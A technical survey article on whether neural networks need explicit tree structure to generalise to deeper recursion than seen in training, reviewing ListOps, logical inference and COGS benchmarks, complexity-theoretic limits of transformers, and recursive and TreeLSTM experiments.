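# Whether neural networks need explicit tree structure to handle deeper recursion than they were trained on

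## What is deeper recursion, and what counts as explicit tree structure?

Recursion, in language and in formal notation, is the nesting of an expression inside a larger expression of the same type, as when a clause contains another clause or a sum contains another sum. The rules of English and arithmetic set no limit on how deep the nesting can go, but every training set has a maximum depth. Neural networks often get almost every new input right up to that depth, then fail soon beyond it. Depth generalisation means correctly handling inputs nested more deeply than any in training.

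One remedy is to organise the network's computation as a tree that shows which parts combine with which. Networks of this kind date back to Jordan Pollack's work in 1990. Researchers disagree about whether a network needs such a tree to handle deeper recursion than it was trained on, or whether something weaker is enough: constraints on its design, repetition of the same computation, earlier training on large amounts of text, or written intermediate steps.

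### Depth, length and arity

Take the expression

`[MAX 2 [MIN 8 5] [SM 7 [MED 1 4 6]]]`

Each operator applies to the list that follows it. MAX and MIN pick the largest and the smallest value, MED picks the median, and SM gives the sum modulo 10, which is the last digit of the sum. Drawn as a tree, the expression has MAX at the top (the root) with three branches: the digit 2, a MIN node and an SM node. Below MIN hang 8 and 5. Below SM hang 7 and a MED node, and below MED hang 1, 4 and 6. The digits are the leaves. Evaluation runs from the leaves to the root:

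1. [MIN 8 5] gives 5 and [MED 1 4 6] gives 4, which leaves [MAX 2 5 [SM 7 4]].
2. 7 + 4 = 11, whose last digit is 1, which leaves [MAX 2 5 1].
3. The largest of 2, 5 and 1 is 5.

MIN and MED can share a round because neither depends on the other's value. MAX depends on the value of SM, and SM depends on the value of MED, so the expression takes at least three rounds if each operator takes one round. Recursion depth is the largest number of operators nested one inside another. Here those operators are MAX, SM and MED, so the depth is 3. *Beam Tree Recursive Cells* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2023) defines it the same way. Arity is the number of arguments an operator takes, which is three for MAX and MED and two for MIN and SM. Length is the number of symbols, which is 15 if an operator and its opening bracket count as one.

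The expression can get longer while its depth stays at 3. Adding digits to the MAX list lengthens it but also raises the arity. Replacing the 2 with [MIN 2 9] lengthens it to 18 symbols without changing the highest arity, and its value is still 5. Depth can also grow with hardly any change in length. For example, [MAX 2 [MIN 8 [SM 7 [MAX 1 [MIN 4 6]]]]] has depth 5 and only 16 symbols.

The three quantities are not fully independent, however. With at most five arguments per operator, an expression of depth 3 can hold at most 31 operators, 31 closing brackets and 125 digits, or 187 symbols. A longer expression must be deeper or have more arguments per operator. A test on long inputs can therefore also test depth, so the details of the split matter. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea trained models on expressions with depth up to 6, length up to 100 and arity up to 5. One of their test sets raises only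 the depth, to between 8 and 10. Another raises the length to between 200 and 1,000 but also allows depths of up to 20. Further test sets raise the arity to 10 or 15, and again allow greater lengths and depths than training did.

### Three families of tests

The worked expression uses the format of ListOps, a dataset Nangia and Bowman (2018) designed to test whether networks can learn to parse, that is, to recover the tree of an input. The answer is always one of ten digits and the classes are balanced, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. The original data contain deeply nested lists but have no separate test for unseen depths. The average tree depth of 9.6 that Nangia and Bowman report is the average depth of a symbol in a tree where every node has exactly two children, which is different from the depth of operator nesting.

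In *The Neural Data Router*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) built a stricter version, with depths 1 to 5 for training, 6 for validation and 7 to 8 for testing, all within 50 symbols. They also ensured that solving an expression of a given depth requires computation down to that depth. The worked expression does not meet this requirement, because a model that ignored the whole SM branch, including the deepest list, would compute the maximum of 2 and 5 and still answer 5. If MED applied to 0, 1 and 6 instead, SM would give 8, and ignoring the branch would produce the wrong answer.

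In the logical inference task, the input is a pair of formulas and the output is the relation between them. Bowman, Potts and Manning (2014), in *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics*, built the formulas from six variables and the words "and", "or" and "not". To label a pair, they listed the assignments of true and false that satisfy each formula and compared the two sets. Seven relations are possible:

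- entailment: the first set lies strictly inside the second, as with *p3* and *(p3 or p2)*
- reverse entailment: the second set lies strictly inside the first
- equivalence: the sets are the same, as with *not (not p1 and not p2)* and *(p1 or p2)*
- negation: the sets do not overlap and together cover every case, as with *not p3* and *p3*
- alternation: the sets do not overlap but leave some cases out
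- cover: the sets overlap and together cover every case
- independence: none of the above

A model that always picks the most frequent relation scores just over 50%. That is a better baseline than guessing uniformly among the seven relations, which would be right about 14% of the time.

This task sorts formulas by their number of connectives, which is only a rough guide to depth. *((p1 and p2) or (p3 and p4))* and *(p1 and (p2 or (p3 and p4)))* both have three connectives, but the first has depth 2 and the second has depth 3. A balanced formula with twelve connectives can have depth 4, the same as a chain of four connectives. Success on formulas with more connectives than in training is therefore evidence about larger structures, and only indirectly about deeper ones.

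COGS uses English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, generated sentences from a grammar and paired each with a logical form, a formula that states its meaning. For "A cat smiled" the logical form is cat(x1) AND smile.agent(x2, x1), where each variable takes its number from the position of a word in the sentence. The test covers 21 kinds of generalisation. Most put a known word into a known structure where it did not occur in training. Three demand structural generalisation, the handling of sentence structures absent from training, and two of these concern recursion:

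- Prepositional phrases: training has "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table", and the test adds "on the floor".
- Clauses: training has "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", and the test has "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced".

COGS gives depth 0 to a phrase with no nesting, so both training sentences have depth 2. Training covers depths 0 to 2 and the test covers depths 3 to 12. An answer is correct only if the whole logical form matches the reference symbol for symbol, so chance accuracy is practically zero, and an answer with one wrong variable number scores the same as a wholly wrong analysis. The upper end of the depth range is hard for people too. Kim and Linzen cite studies in which people understood three to five levels of clause embedding.

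### Three kinds of network

A recurrent network processes a sequence one symbol at a time. It has a hidden state, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, and it updates this state by applying one learned function *R* to the old state and the new symbol: h(t) = R(h(t−1), x(t)). A further layer computes the answer from the last state, which represents the whole input. The best-known kind of recurrent network is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which has learned gates that control how much of the old state it keeps at each step. When the network reaches the 6 in the worked expression, three of the expression's lists are still open, and the state must hold the partial results of all three.

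A transformer processes all the symbols in parallel. Each symbol has its own vector, which every layer updates in two stages. First, self-attention computes how well each position matches each of the others and averages their vectors, weighted by the match. Then a small network transforms each position separately. Csordás and colleagues picture this as a grid with one column per symbol and one row per layer. MED's result, 4, has to reach SM's column before the network can compute SM, and so on up the tree. The usual transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it has a fixed number of steps. If each layer carries out one operation, an expression of depth 8 needs at least eight layers. For tasks such as COGS, a second transformer or LSTM (the decoder) writes the output one symbol at a time, and the pair form a sequence-to-sequence model.

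A pretrained encoder is a network trained on a large body of text before it is used on the task at hand. RoBERTa, for instance, is a transformer trained to fill in hidden words in ordinary English. It produces one vector per word, which also reflects the rest of the sentence, and another model takes these vectors as input. Pretraining complicates the phrase "deeper than in training", because the encoder may well have processed depths that the COGS training set leaves out. Corpus research that Kim and Linzen cite found three to five levels of nesting in real text. Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022) note in *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* that the convention on COGS was at first to allow no pretraining, in order to judge how well a parser generalises from limited data.

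### Degrees of tree structure

Models differ in how much of the tree their designers provide. At the top of the scale, the tree is *supplied*: the model receives the correct tree together with each input. A recursive neural network applies one learned function at every node of that tree, from the leaves to the root. In the simplest version that Bowman and colleagues tested in 2014, a node with children *a* and *b* gets the vector

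y = tanh(M[a; b] + c)

where [a; b] is the two child vectors joined end to end, M is a learned matrix and c a learned vector. M and c are the same at every node, so a deeper tree needs more applications of the function but no new function. Because the function takes two children at a time, a longer list needs extra nodes. The ListOps reference trees combine "[MED" with 1, the result with 4, that result with 6, and the last one with the closing bracket.

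A tree is *induced*, or *latent*, when the model must choose it and learns only from the final answer. The Beam Tree Cell of Ray Chowdhury and Caragea computes a candidate parent for every pair of neighbouring vectors, scores the candidates, replaces a high-scoring pair with its parent, and repeats until one vector remains. It builds several trees in parallel because it could not otherwise undo an early mistake.

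Parsers for COGS often produce a tree as output. The AM parser, which Weißenhorn and colleagues adapted to COGS, predicts a small piece of a graph for each word and a tree that links the words. Fixed rules then combine the pieces along the tree into a meaning. Other systems instead use a grammar's derivations, which record the rules that produced each sentence. In *Compositional Generalization without Trees using Multiset Tagging and Latent Permutations*, Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2023) count one such system as tree-based, although it uses derivations only to generate extra training examples for an ordinary sequence-to-sequence model. The tree is therefore not part of the trained network.

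*Constraints that favour tree-like computation* without building a tree come further down. The Neural Data Router of Csordás and colleagues is a transformer that uses the same weights in every layer. It has a gate that lets a position pass through a layer unchanged until its arguments are ready, and a form of attention that favours the nearest match. These features make it easy to learn to evaluate nested lists from the innermost outwards, though nothing in the model represents a tree. A stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, similarly makes it easier to learn to match brackets. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) added stacks to LSTMs and transformers and found a preference for hierarchical rules without any parse trees in training, but did not test greater depth.

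Models with no explicit tree structure, such as a standard LSTM or transformer, are at the bottom of the scale. Brackets in the input do not move a model up. In *Tree-Structured Composition in Neural Networks without Tree-Structured Architectures*, Bowman, Manning and Potts (2015) gave all their models the same parentheses. The tree models used them to structure their computation, while the LSTM received them as ordinary symbols it could ignore.

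Whether some networks have explicit tree structure is debatable. *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a recurrent network is a special case of a recursive one, because its tree is always the same left-to-right chain. By a loose enough standard, every network has a tree. It makes more sense to reserve "explicit tree structure" for a tree that the model is given, must build or must output, and that determines which parts combine with which. One can check whether a model meets this definition by looking at its design.

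The answer to the title question depends on where this line is drawn. Under the narrow definition, a Neural Data Router that succeeds on deeper lists shows that explicit trees are unnecessary for that task. If its gate and attention count as a form of tree structure, its success doesn't show this. Pretraining raises a similar difficulty. Lindemann and colleagues' parser assigns each word an unordered collection of output symbols and then puts all the symbols in order, without using a tree at either stage. But it takes its word vectors from RoBERTa, and the researchers do not rule out that RoBERTa implicitly captures something like trees.

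### The main positions

Weißenhorn and colleagues argue that structural generalisation requires structure-aware models. They base this on a comparison of model classes on COGS, where every sequence-to-sequence model they examined did far worse on unseen structures than the best parsers with compositionality built in.

Lindemann and colleagues argue that neural networks do not necessarily need trees to handle deeper recursion, and that weaker structural assumptions provide some of the benefit.

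Bowman and colleagues (2015) treat the difference between sequence models and tree models as one of efficiency, since both can learn to use recursive structure but tree models do it better from the same data. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) also reports that a network with the tree's layout built in needs much less data. However, all the sentences in each language it studies have the same depth, so the result does not show whether such a network can handle deeper recursion than it was trained on.

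Csordás and colleagues attribute the problem to the transformer's lack of a way to route intermediate results, which a few changes to its layers can provide. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) supports the related idea of repeating one block more times for harder inputs. Its transformer, trained on Boolean expressions of depth 1 to 8, was still over 90% accurate at depth 14.

Other papers look for the explanation in the training data or the test. In *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026), a small transformer and a quite different architecture both failed beyond their training depth until training included deeper examples. The transformer then lost its ability to handle longer inputs, a trade-off the paper attributes more to the training procedure than to either architecture. *ReCOGS* (2023) challenges the validity of COGS, arguing that incidental details of how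 its logical forms are written greatly affect scores.

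## Why do ordinary sequence models fail on deeper nesting?

To evaluate a nested expression, a network has to keep track of outer operations that it cannot finish yet. It also has to carry out enough steps in sequence, because an outer operation needs the results of the inner ones. Recurrent networks have more trouble keeping track of unfinished operations, while transformers have more trouble carrying out enough sequential steps.

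### Memory in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads from left to right and can store what it has read only in its hidden state. Suppose every level of a ListOps expression opens with either "[MAX 0" or "[SM 0", followed by an inner list. If the level closes right after the inner list, both operators return the inner list's value. If another argument follows, the results can differ. With an inner value of 3 and a further argument of 4, MAX gives 4 and SM gives 7. The network therefore has to remember each level's operator until that level closes. With *d* levels open, there are 2^*d* possible sequences of operators, and telling them apart takes *d* bits of memory.

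Matching brackets also takes more memory as nesting gets deeper. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof by Hewitt and colleagues that a recurrent network needs memory proportional to *D* log *k* to process *k* types of bracket nested up to *D* deep. A hidden state of fixed size must therefore fail at some depth, but that depth may be very large. A state of 128 numbers with 32 bits each has 4,096 bits, in principle enough for thousands of levels of the ListOps example, so a failure at depth 7 or 8 is unlikely to come from a lack of memory.

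The load also depends on the order of the symbols. In postfix notation, each operator comes after its arguments. The expression [MAX 2 [MIN 8 [SM 7 [MAX 1 [MIN 4 6]]]]] has depth 5, and one way to write it in postfix is

`4 6 MIN 1 MAX 7 SM 8 MIN 2 MAX`

A network that reads this from left to right gets 4, 4, 1, 1 and finally 2. It never has to store more than two values at a time, and wouldn't even if such a chain were 500 levels deep.

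Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, developed a measure of this load for trees in which every operator has two arguments. They give each node a memory rank. A leaf has rank 0, and a node whose children have ranks *a* and *b*, with *a* at least as large as *b*, has rank

max(*a*, *b* + 1)

The formula assumes that the network works out the more demanding child first, then stores its single result while working out the other. A chain like the one above has rank 1 at any depth, while a tree that branches fully at every level has a rank equal to its depth. Yehudai and colleagues proved that a recurrent network's memory must grow at least in proportion to the rank. They also constructed a five-layer recurrent network whose state grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes if the symbols arrive in the best order.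 In the worst order, the network may have to store an amount proportional to the whole input. Greater depth therefore raises the memory load only for some tree shapes and some orders.

### Steps in transformers

A transformer has a separate vector for every symbol, so storage is less of a problem. It is limited by its number of layers, though it does not need a separate layer for each level of nested operators.

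In a chain of eight Boolean operators, each AND or OR can have one known argument and receive the other from the operator below. "AND 1" leaves the incoming value unchanged, "AND 0" always gives 0, "OR 1" always gives 1, and NOT swaps 0 and 1, so each operator is one of just four functions from one bit to one bit. Combining neighbouring operators in pairs reduces the chain from eight functions to four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds. A chain of 1,024 operators takes ten rounds. Branching formulas need a more careful method, but *The Boolean formula value problem is in ALOGTIME* (Buss, 1987) proves that the time still grows only with the logarithm of the formula's length if enough of the work happens in parallel.

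Could a fixed number of rounds be enough for all formulas? Complexity theory approaches this question through circuits. A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes inputs of one length only, so solving a problem requires a series of circuits, one for each length. Two classes of problems matter here:

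- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length, but the depth stays the same. A gate may take any number of inputs and test whether at least *k* of them are 1.
- NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. The number of gates is again at most polynomial, and each gate takes at most two inputs.

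Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Complexity theorists generally expect NC1 to contain more, and the results below assume that it does.

*An optimal parallel algorithm for formula evaluation* (Buss, Cook and colleagues, 1990) shows that evaluating Boolean formulas is complete for NC1. This means the problem is in NC1 and very simple circuits can translate every other problem in NC1 into it. If constant-depth circuits could evaluate all Boolean formulas, they could therefore solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

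Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that TC0 circuits can reproduce whatever a transformer with a fixed number of layers computes, as long as the number of bits in each of its internal values grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. So no such transformer can evaluate every Boolean formula, unless TC0 and NC1 are the same class.

Making the network wider does not help much. Yehudai and colleagues showed that the limit still applies if the number of parameters grows polynomially with the input. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) extends the limit from Boolean formulas to arithmetic by translating NOT *x* into 1 − *x*, *x* AND *y* into *x* × *y*, and *x* OR *y* into 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). ListOps directly includes the problem of evaluating Boolean formulas, since MAX and MIN act as OR and AND on the digits 0 and 1, and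 formulas without NOT are just as hard.

Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their result is asymptotic. It applies to sufficiently long inputs, and a transformer may well solve short ones. The result also concerns input length rather than nesting depth. If the nesting stays below a fixed bound, a constant-depth circuit can work through the levels one by one.

### What a limited number of layers can do

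Yao and colleagues constructed a transformer with *D* + 1 layers that checks whether brackets of several types match, if they are nested at most *D* deep. In each layer, every unmatched bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on the side where its partner should be. If the two form a pair, they cancel, and the next pair outwards becomes adjacent. A second transformer predicts which brackets may come next and needs only two layers for any *D*. The first layer computes the depth at each position, and the second uses the depths to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

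Matching brackets thus does not require more layers as the nesting grows, but evaluating their contents does. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) combines the two tasks in a construction for Boolean formulas in postfix notation. A fixed number of layers first finds the positions of each operator's two arguments. These positions amount to the formula's tree, which the network obtains from the plain string. A block of layers then repeats, and each pass computes the values of the operators whose arguments are known. A shortcut similar to the pairing of functions above halves the remaining depth each time, so the number of passes grows only with the logarithm of the formula's length.

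Because the number of layers needed grows only logarithmically with input length, a fixed number of layers can handle long inputs. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) calculates how long for regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. In its construction, 32 layers are enough for strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for strings of up to 440,000. The paper does not do this calculation for Boolean formulas, but the exponential relation between layers and length suggests that the theoretical limit on their length might also be high.

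Making a transformer wider is a poor substitute for adding layers. *Trees in Transformers* (He, Sedoc and Rodu, 2021) constructs a one-layer transformer that identifies the tree of any input up to *n* symbols long, in effect by memorising every possible input. If the tree's nodes have *M* different labels, the construction needs a width of about the square root of *n*(*M* + 3)^*n*. Even with a single label and inputs of 20 symbols, that is about 4.7 million numbers per symbol.

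### Three requirements for a network

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2024), in *On the Design Space Between Transformers and Recursive Neural Nets*, approach the problem from the side of network design. They list three abilities that a network may need for tasks such as ListOps:

- Operating in any order. The innermost list can be anywhere in the input. In [MAX 2 [MIN 8 5] [SM 7 [MED 1 4 6]]], one of the first lists to evaluate is the last one to appear.
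- Leaving waiting values unchanged. The 2 in the MAX list has to survive intact until the network has evaluated MED and then SM.
- Adapting the number of steps. A deeper expression may need more rounds of computation, with no upper limit.

Recurrent networks have difficulty with the first requirement because they process symbols strictly from left to right. Standard transformers can attend to any position, but they have no gate to protect a waiting value, and they always run the same number of layers. A model does not need an explicit tree to meet any of the three requirements.

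In the same paper, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea trained an ordinary transformer on a million ListOps expressions of depth up to 6, with the same limits on length and arity as in their 2023 tests. Its accuracy was 63% at depths 8 to 10. On the longer test expressions, it was 19% at 200 to 300 symbols and 10%, no better than guessing, at 900 to 1,000. In the logical inference task, after training on formulas with at most six connectives, accuracy fell from 91% at seven connectives to 52% at twelve, about what a model would score by always choosing the most frequent relation.

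### An attempt to separate depth from length

Some of these tests make expressions longer and deeper at the same time. Zhiyuan He (2026), in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, varied the two separately. The network was GPT-2, a standard transformer, with an output layer that chooses between 0 and 1. Its training data were Boolean expressions in postfix notation with at most five operators. The test expressions had up to 14 operators and depths up to 7. The table gives the accuracy in percent, where guessing would score about 50:

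| Depth | 5 operators | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 86 | 70 | 66 | 67 | 80 | 67 | 74 | 70 | – |
| 5 | 98 | 82 | 57 | 56 | 59 | 62 | 68 | 66 | 56 | 68 |
| 6 | – | 64 | 54 | 53 | 61 | 54 | 58 | 53 | 58 | 59 |
| 7 | – | – | 48 | 53 | 56 | 51 | 54 | 53 | 52 | 53 |

Zhiyuan He found that accuracy has an average correlation of −0.92 with depth when the number of operators is fixed, and −0.21 with the number of operators when depth is fixed. He concluded that depth is a far greater challenge for transformers than length.

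The table supports a weaker conclusion, because five operators in a chain have depth 5. Training therefore already covered depths 4 and 5, and only the last two rows show new depths. Yet at depth 4, accuracy falls from 100% to 70% with only two more operators than in training. The published correlations exclude much of this drop because they omit the five-operator column. Including it changes the correlation with the number of operators from −0.31 to about −0.60 at depth 4, and from −0.18 to about −0.50 at depth 5.

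Each correlation with depth rests on only three or four values, and it measures how closely they follow a line, not how steep the line is. An expression of depth 6 also has at least six operators, so the table has no cases where depth exceeds the training range but the number of operators does not. Still, among expressions with the same number of operators, deeper ones are generally harder. At ten operators, for example, accuracy falls from 80% at depth 4 to 62%, 54% and 51% at depths 5, 6 and 7. Depth therefore matters in this experiment, but adding operators at a depth seen in training also lowers accuracy.

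In a second experiment, Zhiyuan He applied the final output layer of a six-layer network to the last symbol's vector after each layer, to see when the correct answer emerged. For an expression of depth 2, the score for the correct answer was 0.78 after the second layer. For one of depth 5, it was 0.33 after the fourth layer and 0.85 after the fifth. Adding an operator without increasing the depth hardly changed the pattern. Zhiyuan He infers that the network evaluates operators level by level in successive layers, and handles operators on the same level in parallel.

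This inference is based on five expressions, and a network could answer all of them correctly without evaluating the deeper operators. In each, the outermost operator is an OR whose first argument is either 1 or "1 OR 1", so the answer is 1 whatever the deeper operators return. The scores also jump at the fifth layer for depths 3, 4 and 5, whereas level-by-level evaluation would suggest a later jump for each additional level.

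### Are too few layers the reason?

According to Zhiyuan He, each layer can process only one level of recursion, so a transformer cannot handle more levels than it has layers. If this limit explained the failures, an eight-layer network should handle several more levels than a four-layer one. In the paper's tests, however, the accuracies of the small four-layer and large eight-layer versions differed by at most one percentage point at every depth up to 10.

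Zhiyuan He interprets this as a flaw in the architecture that larger models will not fix. But the result is also evidence against the explanation based on layers. The networks failed at the same depths even though some had twice as many layers as others, so something else must have limited them first.

A network can fail because no setting of its weights would give the right answers, or because training does not find a setting that would. The TC0 argument is about the first kind of failure, and only for sufficiently long inputs, so it does not rule out that an eight-layer transformer could evaluate formulas with 14 operators. But training on formulas with at most five operators does little to favor a method that works for 14. Many settings of the weights fit the short formulas equally well, and most of them may be wrong on longer or deeper ones. Which setting training finds depends on the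 network's inductive bias.

Other experiments show a gap between what networks can represent and what they learn. Jerad and colleagues trained transformers to recognise true Boolean formulas in postfix notation, the problem for which they had constructed a solution. The best of five runs reached 67% accuracy with a fixed number of layers and 75% when the number of repetitions grew with the logarithm of the length. For formulas in the usual notation, with operators between their arguments, the figures were 80% and 78%. The extra steps helped moderately with postfix notation and not at all with the usual notation, and accuracy on postfix formulas remained far below the 100% that the theory allows.

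He et al. also warn that a transformer may not learn a tree structure even when it could. In one of their tasks, the network had to add the values of each node's parent and grandparent to the node's own value. On trees no deeper than those in training, a standard transformer scored 13%. A version that also received each node's position in the tree scored 14%, so missing information about the tree cannot have been the main obstacle.

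*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the nesting depth a network could handle varied with the depth of its training data, not with its number of layers (2 to 12).

There is also evidence that the number of layers matters. In a 2025 study, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on regular languages and found that the number of layers needed for successful training grew with the logarithm of the input length, closely matching their theory. The two sets of findings are compatible because a network needs enough layers to learn the task for inputs of a given size, but even after learning it, the network may still fail on deeper inputs than it saw in training.

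### More steps, with or without a tree

The complexity results show that a network needs more sequential computation as formulas grow, but not that it needs explicit tree structure. A looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly, can provide the extra steps by running for longer. Yehudai and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that provides them by writing down intermediate results one at a time. Zhiyuan He's proposed remedy adds steps by repeatedly finding the parts of an expression that are ready to evaluate and replacing them with their values.

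*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a network that combines attention with a linear recurrent network, in which the new state is a linear function of the old one. This linearity makes it easier to train in parallel. If the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ, neither a transformer nor a linear recurrent network alone can evaluate all Boolean formulas, even with blank symbols added to the input as working space. A network with both kinds of layer can evaluate them if it has enough blank symbols. Whether it needs the blank symbols is an open question.

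Among these constructions, the transformers of Yehudai and colleagues are in effect given the tree, because their input includes each node's parent and depth. The construction of Jerad and colleagues receives only the postfix string. A network must somehow establish which parts belong together, but in principle it can do this without being given a tree.

In a recursive neural network given the correct tree, the tree determines which parts to combine, and a deeper tree automatically adds computation steps. A standard transformer has neither advantage. If the recursive network does better on deeper inputs, we can't tell from the comparison alone whether the tree's grouping of the parts or the additional steps made the difference.

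## What does a network gain when it is given the correct tree?

When the correct tree comes with the input, a recursive neural network only has to learn one function that joins two vectors into one.

### One function for every node

In its simplest version, this function is y = tanh(M[a; b] + c) for children with vectors *a* and *b*. ListOps trees branch to the left within each list, so the network processes [MAX 2 [MIN 8 5] [SM 7 [MED 1 4 6]]] like this:

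1. "[MIN" combines with 8, the result with 5, and that result with the closing bracket. The last vector should represent 5.
2. "[MED" combines in the same way with 1, 4, 6 and its closing bracket, which should give a vector for 4.
3. "[SM" combines with 7, then with the vector from the MED list, then with its bracket. The result should represent 1, the last digit of 11.
4. "[MAX" combines with 2, with the vectors from the MIN and SM lists, and with the last bracket. The root's vector should represent 5, and a final layer turns it into a digit.

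The expression has 15 symbols and takes 14 compositions, because a binary tree of any shape needs one composition fewer than it has leaves. Some of the vectors represent unfinished lists. After "[MAX 2 [MIN 8 5]", for example, the vector has to represent a maximum that is 5 so far. Nangia and Bowman chose left-branching trees because the operator comes first. With right-branching trees, the network would have to store a whole list until it reached the operator.

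The simple function sends everything through M and tanh at every node, so it can easily distort a value that has to survive many levels. Tai, Socher and Manning (2015), in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, adapted the gates of the LSTM to trees. In their TreeLSTM, every node has a hidden state *h* and a memory cell *c*. A node whose children have states h₁ and h₂ and cells c₁ and c₂ computes:

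- input gate: i = σ(A₁h₁ + A₂h₂ + a)
- forget gates: f₁ = σ(B₁₁h₁ + B₁₂h₂ + b) and f₂ = σ(B₂₁h₁ + B₂₂h₂ + b)
- output gate: o = σ(D₁h₁ + D₂h₂ + d)
- new content: u = tanh(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + e)
- memory cell: c = i ⊙ u + f₁ ⊙ c₁ + f₂ ⊙ c₂
- hidden state: h = o ⊙ tanh(c)

The capital letters are learned matrices, and a, b, d and e are learned vectors. σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. Each child has its own forget gate, so a node can keep one child's memory and discard the other's. When a node combines "a maximum of 5 so far" with a 1, the network can set f₁ close to 1 and f₂ and i close to 0, which leaves the first memory almost unchanged. If every node had only one child, the TreeLSTM would be an ordinary LSTM.

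### Why depth should not matter, and why accuracy still falls

If the function gives the right result for every pair of vectors it can receive, the innermost lists get the right values. The lists around them then contain only digits and correct values, so they get the right values too, and so on up to the root, however deep the expression is.

This reasoning holds only if a finished list worth 4 has nearly the same effect as the digit 4, and if training covers the pairs that occur in deeper inputs. Such coverage is realistic in ListOps because every finished list has one of only ten values. MED has the most complicated unfinished lists, since the network must track how often each digit has appeared. But with at most five arguments, only 1,001 collections of digits are possible before the last argument arrives.

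In practice, a learned function is only approximately right. Suppose each composition is correct 99% of the time, errors are independent, and no later operation hides an error. The chance of getting all 50 compositions right in a 50-composition expression is then 0.99^50, or about 60%. For the 14 compositions in the worked expression, it is 87%. With 99.9% accuracy per composition, the chance of getting all 50 right rises to 95%.

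This calculation depends only on the number of compositions, so a bushy tree and a chain with 50 compositions each have the same chance of success. Real errors are less regular. Many have no effect on the output of MAX. In the worked expression, for example, a wrong value in the SM branch changes the result only if it exceeds 5. But the network uses the same function everywhere, so it may repeat the same mistake throughout an expression. Small distortions can also build up until the function treats one value as another at a later node.

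### Logical formulas

In 2014, Bowman and colleagues trained two recursive networks on about 60,000 pairs of logical formulas with at most four connectives, then tested them on formulas with up to twelve. One network used the simple function, and the other added a term, tanh(aᵀTb), which multiplies the two children's vectors together using a learned array T. Both were over 98% accurate on new formulas of the sizes used in training, and their accuracy fell gradually on larger ones.

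The more powerful function did better on small formulas but declined faster as formulas grew. It had about eight times as many parameters, and Bowman and colleagues suspect that it learned many particular small trees instead of a general way of combining parts.

The possible truth tables of logical formulas are harder to cover in training than the possible values in ListOps. Each formula in a pair can use up to four variables, which allow 2^16 = 65,536 truth tables. Formulas with few connectives can express only some of these. A node in a larger formula can therefore receive inputs whose truth tables never occurred in training, even though the rules for "and", "or" and "not" stay the same.

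These experiments had no sequence model for comparison. On ordinary English, trees gave only a small advantage. When Tai and colleagues tested models on sorting film-review sentences into five classes from very negative to very positive, a TreeLSTM scored 51.0% and the best sequential LSTM scored 49.1%. In 2015, Bowman and colleagues proposed that the advantage might be small because sequence models learn to use recursive structure without having it built in.

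To test this, they trained three tree models and an LSTM on pairs of logical formulas, using three training sets:

- 62,000 pairs with at most three connectives
- 90,000 pairs with at most four
- 160,000 pairs with at most six

The test set had about 58,000 pairs with up to twelve connectives. With the largest training set, the tree models reached 98.4% to 98.9% accuracy on the training data, and the LSTM reached 94.8%. The tree models' accuracy fell smoothly as the formulas grew larger. The LSTM's fell faster, especially when it was trained on formulas with at most four connectives. In that case it lost 10 points between four and five connectives, while the next-worst model lost 4.4.

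The LSTM did much better when trained on formulas with up to six connectives. Its accuracy fell only about 3 points just beyond the training limit, and it generalised better than the best tree model trained on at most three. It still trailed the tree models in every experiment. Its accuracy grew with more data about as fast as theirs, so more data of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap.

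This was early evidence for both sides. The tree models learned more from the same data, but a network without a tree could also handle larger formulas than it had seen. It is unclear whether the LSTM mainly needed additional pairs or more complex formulas, because the larger training sets contained both. Raising the limit from three to six also made the jump to twelve smaller.

Two later studies repeated the test with training on up to six connectives. Shen (2022), in *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods*, compared several functions on the correct tree, including a gated recursive cell. In this cell, a small two-layer network computes new content *u* and three gates from the children's vectors *a* and *b*. The parent is then

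LN(σ(z) ⊙ a + σ(g) ⊙ b + σ(k) ⊙ u)

where LN rescales the vector and z, g and k control the gates. The cell can thus pass on either child almost unchanged. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea used a version of it both on the correct tree and from left to right. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Function | Order of composition | Study | 8 connectives | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple function | Correct tree | Shen | 98 | 96 | 96 |
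| Gated recursive cell | Correct tree | Shen | 96 | 95 | 92 |
| Gated recursive cell | Correct tree | Ray Chowdhury and Caragea | 97 | 95 | 94 |
| TreeLSTM | Correct tree | Shen | 92 | 88 | 86 |
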